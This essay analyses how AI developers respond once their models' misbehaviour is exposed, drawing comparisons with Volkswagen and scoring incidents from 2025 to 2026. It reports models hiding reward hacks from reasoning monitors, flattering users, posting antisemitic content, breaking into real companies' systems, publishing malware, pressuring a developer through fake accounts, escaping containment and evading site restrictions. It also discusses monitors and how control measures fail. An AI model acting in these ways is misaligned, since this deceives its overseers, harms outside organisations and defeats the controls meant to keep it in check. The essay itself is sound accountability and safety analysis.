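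The largest possible harms from misaligned AI would fall mostly on people other than its developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the views of 272 experts, one anonymous participant observes that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI powerful enough to automate the economy, but nobody would be left to hold them liable if it caused human extinction. The participant expects this to push developers to rush and to spend too little on safety. This is one participant's comment, not a finding of the study, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence on polluters, whose shares fell by little more than their expected legal costs.

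When Volkswagen stopped selling diesels in the United States, its competitors gained customers, but the rest of the car market was largely unaffected. An AI developer that pauses may fall behind in a race it believes will be decisive. It may also doubt that pausing makes anyone safer, since a less careful rival could win instead. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes safety as a collective action problem. The benefits are spread widely while the burdens fall on a few, so each company is tempted to rely on the others.

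A pause that everyone joined would solve this. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues against a pause, and its author tells a critic in the discussion that enough countries are very unlikely to agree, leaving either a pause by too small a group or no pause. This objection is much weaker against smaller corrections, because a developer can usually withdraw one feature or retrain one model without losing the race. Exposure is therefore more likely to lead to those corrections than to a pause.

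### When training removes only the sign

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, including reward hacks. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly, such as code that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

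Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a longer account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the same run, features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
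| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The 61% figure counts hacking-related words, so it fell much faster than the number of shortcuts mentioned. Anyone who judged the model by those words would have reported a large improvement, even though shortcuts increased and hidden ones roughly quadrupled.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall in the affected run. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

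Volkswagen's 2014 recall also addressed only the visible sign of the problem, as did Amazon's alleged pauses of Project Nessie. Volkswagen's decision to do this was deliberate and proven, while Amazon's is only alleged. At Google, nobody decided to hide anything, but training still produced a model that hid the problem. An honest developer can therefore accidentally build something like a defeat device.

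Publicity could make this more likely, because when the alarming evidence is a passage of a model's reasoning, the fastest way to stop the bad press is to train the model not to write such passages. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A company under more pressure, or with less patience, might penalise it, and outsiders who see only the model's answers could not tell.

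Volkswagen's engineers had a hard problem, but they knew which code to delete. It is unclear whether anyone knows how to remove the fault from a misaligned AI model. CSIS warns that experiments can neither fully explain why misaligned behaviour emerges nor confidently prevent it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether current lines of research will be enough as models become more capable.

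A developer can still restrict a model that it doesn't know how to repair. *Deployment corrections* (2023) proposes that developers prepare for this in advance, with measures that range from blocking particular users to taking a model off the market. The paper excludes models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public, because nobody can enforce such restrictions on copies that other people hold. Public weights also make misconduct easier to prove, since the developer cannot quietly change a model that outsiders have already downloaded.

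The sixth premise, that the fix lasts, is harder to judge for AI than for cars. A repaired Volkswagen stays repaired for as long as it is on the road, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Misbehaviour can disappear because the developer retired the model, even though the training method that produced the misbehaviour is still in use. To score a 2 for duration, a correction would have to hold through several new models. Testers would also need new tests, because a model may have learned the old ones from its training data.

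### Whether a warning shot would change anything

AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for an early failure that does limited harm but reveals a greater danger. Some expect one to lead to measures that arguments alone have not achieved, such as strict regulation or a pause in AI development. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* reports that many researchers think harmful incidents or near misses will be necessary before costly measures become politically possible.

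According to an answer to the LessWrong question *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, developers would know that a model was both capable and clearly misaligned if they caught it subverting security measures in a way that made sense only as an escape attempt. The answer doesn't claim that developers are likely to catch a model doing this, and it predicts that milder incidents would persuade far fewer people.

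Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 essay that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to shut it down. He imagined a company where a huge number of copies of an AI, working at once, do most of the research. One copy tries to break out and the company stops it. Employees who already worried about misalignment would want to shut the model down. Others would reply that models sometimes do strange things, that this one got the idea from stories about AI, and that after some retraining it no longer tries to escape. They would add that the other copies are doing valuable work and that competitors aren't stopping.

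The argument is persuasive because each reply is plausible on its own. It is strongest for a single attempt. It is harder to claim that a model was imitating fiction if the company keeps catching attempts after retraining, or if the model makes careful preparations that no story would have suggested. CARB gradually discredited Volkswagen's excuses in much the same way, but its staff worked for the state and did not depend on Volkswagen's sales.

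Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, doubts that governments would do better. After a pandemic that killed millions, governments did not agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, though by his account only a handful of researchers wanted to do such research. AI, by contrast, has enormous commercial interests behind it. Commenters replied that governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that they repaired computers for the year 2000 and helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons before any disaster occurred. One suggested that the response depends on factors such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally and whether they have options ready. Soares's example is a single case, so it supports pessimism but doesn't justify much confidence in it.

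The activist Holly Elmore raises a different objection in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, arguing that people will recognise an AI disaster as a warning only if somebody has already explained to them what it would mean. She imagines a misaligned AI that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, lawyers protect their clients, and much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the cause. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on the essay, writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Almost by definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug.

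Reactions to the Hugging Face incident support part of this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. Higgins saw it as a case of badly designed restrictions and a media panic.

Some people did change their minds. The economist Joshua Gans had argued against slowing AI down before there was evidence of harm. In *It's worse* (2026), he writes that the moment to act on evidence has come. Two weeks later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Commenters on Soares's essay had cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate now looks too low. But until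 the other companies agree, a company gives up very little by calling on everyone to slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of two competing developers to explain why fear alone may not slow them. A disaster would hurt both, whichever caused it. Suppose each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it finishes first. The expected loss is then the same whoever finishes first, so a warning shot that makes the disaster look worse gives neither a reason to let the other finish first.

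A warning shot can make AI developers hurry. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance. It would then believe that finishing first reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If it expects a disaster to cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $100 billion. If a warning shot raises the estimate to $5 trillion, the reduction is worth $500 billion, and the developer has more reason to hurry. Its rival may hurry for the same reason, because each may believe that it is the more careful one.

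The result depends on the assumption that somebody will finish the race. It also concerns how bad people think a disaster would be, whereas a developer may learn from a warning shot that its own model is more dangerous than it had believed, which could remove its reason for wanting to win. The paper acknowledges that a severe enough warning shot would help if it led governments to make developers liable for the harm, because liability changes what each developer stands to gain.

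Researchers could also try to produce the evidence on purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how to set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots. But the safer and more controlled a demonstration is, the easier it is to dismiss as staged.

One commenter on Elmore's essay thinks the debate puts too much weight on political will, and that accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers a real failure to study in detail, as investigators do after a plane crash. This fits misaligned AI fairly well, because a developer that already wants a fix may need information more than pressure. But air accident investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and take as long as they need, whereas OpenAI's outside investigators worked for six days with what the company gave them.

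## What AI developers did after misbehaviour became public

Between April 2025 and September 2026, five large AI developers had to respond to misbehaviour by their own models. Most acted within days or weeks, far faster than Volkswagen, but outsiders could check very little of what they changed. In most of these incidents, no court or regulator has found that the company broke a rule, so the scores below reflect only whether the company fixed the fault.

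### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote. VentureBeat (2025) reports that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

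The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, which each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, though none measured flattery, and the users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had found the company's first explanation thin but welcomed the fuller second one.

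It was unusually easy for exposure to work in this case because anyone with an account could see the fault, customers could switch to other chatbots, and OpenAI still had the old version. The quick withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat a fault that is expensive to fix.

Some customers enjoy a fault, and the risk of losing them discourages the company from correcting it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which the company said was much less sycophantic. Many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying customers within days and then made GPT-5 warmer. It didn't remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

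The developer never reinstated the April update, so the correction scores a 2, with a 1 for duration because it is less than three years old. Flattery is still common among AI models, though. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

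Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The same day, xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok's written replies.

Four days later the company apologised. It blamed a change to Grok's instructions, live for 16 hours, that told the chatbot not to worry about causing offence and to match the tone of the posts it answered. xAI said this had led Grok to repeat the views of extremist users. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please, a problem similar to GPT-4o's but with much uglier results. The historian Angus Johnston disputed the explanation because, in one widely shared example, Grok had introduced bigotry into a conversation that contained none.

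People at xAI may not have wanted the chatbot to praise Hitler, but someone there chose to make it more provocative. That makes xAI more to blame than OpenAI, which was trying to make a more helpful model, but less than Volkswagen, which deliberately cheated on emissions tests.

Outsiders could check part of the fix because xAI had published Grok's instructions in May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. They could see the company add an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, then remove it in July. xAI had also promised in May to review changes to the instructions more carefully and to monitor Grok around the clock, but two months later a bad change still ran for 16 hours.

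The July correction didn't last. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used to disinfect against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. French prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X.

The US government had more leverage over xAI than most customers did. On 14 July 2025, six days after the posts, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The scandal wasn't enough to make the department cancel xAI's contract, though the timing isn't evidence that it was rewarding the company, because contracts like these take months to arrange.

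Wired reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, had dropped xAI from a planned agreement because of the posts. In September, the GSA signed an agreement with xAI that offered Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. xAI scores 1 for penalty because it lost a customer for a couple of months. It scores 1 for correction and 0 for duration.

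### Claude in real companies' systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in a partner's setup had left the connection open.

Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to look for these incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, it found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

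Anthropic's first explanation turned out to be wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were simulated. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

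In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and edited its inputs to make it clearer that the targets were real. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Another model, Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. A third stopped after identifying the systems as real, but continued in most reruns.

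If Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, sealing the test environment would have looked like a complete fix. Sealing it would have prevented these break-ins, but the models would have remained just as reckless.

By the end of August Anthropic had made several changes:

- It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It restarted them with a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave the test and alerts a person.
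- It paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for staff to review them.
- It asked testing partners to check that their systems were sealed, to tell models explicitly what was off limits, and to watch the tests live.

Anthropic also simulated the conditions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

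It isn't clear what produced the improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute had caught Mythos 5 misbehaving in its own tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used false identities to press a real developer to approve harmful code. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise that someone is testing them. If they behave better because they realise this, some of the improvement could disappear outside the laboratory. Anthropic is cautious about the result, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

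Some critics suspected that the disclosure was a boast. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who joked that Anthropic wanted to look better than OpenAI because it had "got 3". A report that a model can break into companies does advertise the model's abilities, but the September report made Anthropic's models look less trustworthy than the July one had, which makes that motive less likely.

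Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, but the confirmations do not show what either developer changed afterwards, so both get question marks.

### OpenAI's two pauses

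OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in early July 2026. The company first stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

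OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI gave two reasons for tightening security. One was the breach, and the other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The second reason would have applied even if the agents had never accessed Hugging Face.

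Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by saying its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Thirteen days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some of its training. Axios observed that neither company was stopping altogether. Fortune (2026) questioned OpenAI's monitors because they rely partly on models' written reasoning, which can be misleading. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise this risk.

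On 20 September, soon after the new monitoring was introduced, an unreleased model that was supposed to be cut off from the internet found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

| Stage | OpenAI's August procedure | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Human response | Staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | Someone acknowledged the alert after three minutes |
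| Stopping the run | Staff pause the activity if they can't rule it out | Automatic shutdown failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about 2.5 hours later |

Monitoring therefore detected the misbehaviour, but the controls meant to stop it failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company also abandoned the training of the model involved and planned a new run. In October, OpenAI went further and decided to train its frontier (most advanced) models without any internet access, according to Campbell's (2026) *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

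OpenAI set out its new arrangements in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, even if the researcher's program has no off switch of its own. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, to find gaps before another model does.

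The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic system gives the order. If detection and acknowledgement took as long as they did on 20 September, the model would still have about 18 minutes before that order. OpenAI says its systems now stop a run automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet, which should remove the human delay. This step failed in September, and only another escape or a realistic drill could show that it now works.

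Outsiders also depend on OpenAI to tell them about most incidents. In September it disclosed six more and introduced a formal reporting policy, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, but an internal safety group decides when staff disagree. TechSpot reports that in June, before the policy was introduced, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

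### The scores

The scores are for penalty, correction and lasting correction, in that order.

| Incident | Who found it | First change | Who could check the fix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users and OpenAI | Two days after full release | Anyone with an account | 0/2/1 |
| Grok posts, July 2025 | Users of X | Same day | Anyone, in part | 1/1/0 |
| Claude break-ins, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic | Within about a month | Anthropic, METR and testing partners | ?/1/1 |
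| Meta and Google break-ins, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | ?/?/? |
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, after an internal service failed | Almost immediately | OpenAI, and two outside groups briefly | ?/1/0 |
| OpenAI escape, September 2026 | OpenAI's monitors | About 2.5 hours after the alert | OpenAI | ?/1/1 |

The score of 0 for OpenAI's July correction is debatable. The changes were meant to stop models from getting out of supposedly closed environments, and a second model got out of one 11 weeks later. But it used a different gap and only asked a chatbot some questions. Someone who counted only break-ins to other companies would give the correction a 1.

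The question marks for penalty mean that investigations are still open. The pauses were expensive, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, but they weren't penalties because the companies chose to bear the expense to fix their products.

### Which changes exposure caused

A change that follows an incident may have happened without it. Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month in April 2026 and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Both steps came months before its July disclosure.

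OpenAI had also paused a model without outside pressure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the following weeks.

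Even when an incident clearly led to a change, publicity may have added little. OpenAI restricted its research models as soon as it understood the July breach, and it would have had to deal with agents that attacked other companies even if no reporter had heard about the attacks. Publicity probably mattered more for later steps, such as the outside investigation and the regular reports.

The clearest effect of exposure was on a competitor. Anthropic had held the records of its own break-ins for months, and says it searched them because OpenAI had gone public. Similarly, workplaces near an employer named in an OSHA press release improved their safety. The Anthropic example is a single case and rests on the company's word, but a company has little reason to credit a rival for its own diligence.

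### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have given outsiders access because so much of the evidence stays inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have this access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

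The terms differ, and they have changed quickly:

| | METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October | METR's assessment inside Anthropic, November | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One internal report | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | An agreed scope for each |
| Can the company block publication? | Yes | No | No, but it can ask for delays |
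| Can it remove passages? | Yes | Yes, if the information isn't public | Yes, if the information is confidential |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms and report that Anthropic removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written under the newer terms, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw far more this time, but Anthropic also removed far more. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

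Withholding details that could speed up AI research is sensible for safety, but it also leaves readers unable to judge the conclusions for themselves. METR did secure the right to say when its findings depended on something it had to leave out, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

With this access, METR still found something that outsiders could not have. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

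Anthropic treats the speed of its research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are socially too close to Anthropic's, and it has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR acknowledges some of these social ties, and the November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models.

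Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't dismiss its supervisors. A court backs RealPage's monitor but not METR, though METR, unlike the monitor, publishes its findings. An evaluator with no power to give orders can still provide evidence, as the road tests did for California's regulators, provided that some authority is ready to act on it.

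### Subpoenas and pledges

The Federal Trade Commission might be such an authority. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

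Companies can challenge a subpoena but can't ignore it, so these demands are binding, unlike the pauses and embedded evaluators. They are only requests for evidence, and the commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

If the Federal Trade Commission brings a case, it will have to show that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. Unfair treatment may be hard to prove because the victims of these break-ins were mostly other organisations. A false statement about safeguards would be easier to prove. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first violation of its broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It usually obtains an order instead, and can seek heavy fines if the company later breaches it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had breached an earlier order. For AI developers, an order that turned promises about monitoring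 into legal duties could matter more than any fine. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Anthropic describes one of the commitments as a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

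Neither date has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept their word. The Accord followed a summer of incidents, but the timing alone doesn't show that the incidents caused it. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards for those controls are due. The companies hire the auditors themselves, as employers do under New York City's law on hiring software.

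OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, though it calls a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, an aspiration. It also urges governments to impose security requirements on developers in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Until governments do, the Accord's main legal force may be indirect. If a company tells its customers that outside auditors check its models and then hires none, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive, but only if its commissioners decide to bring a case.
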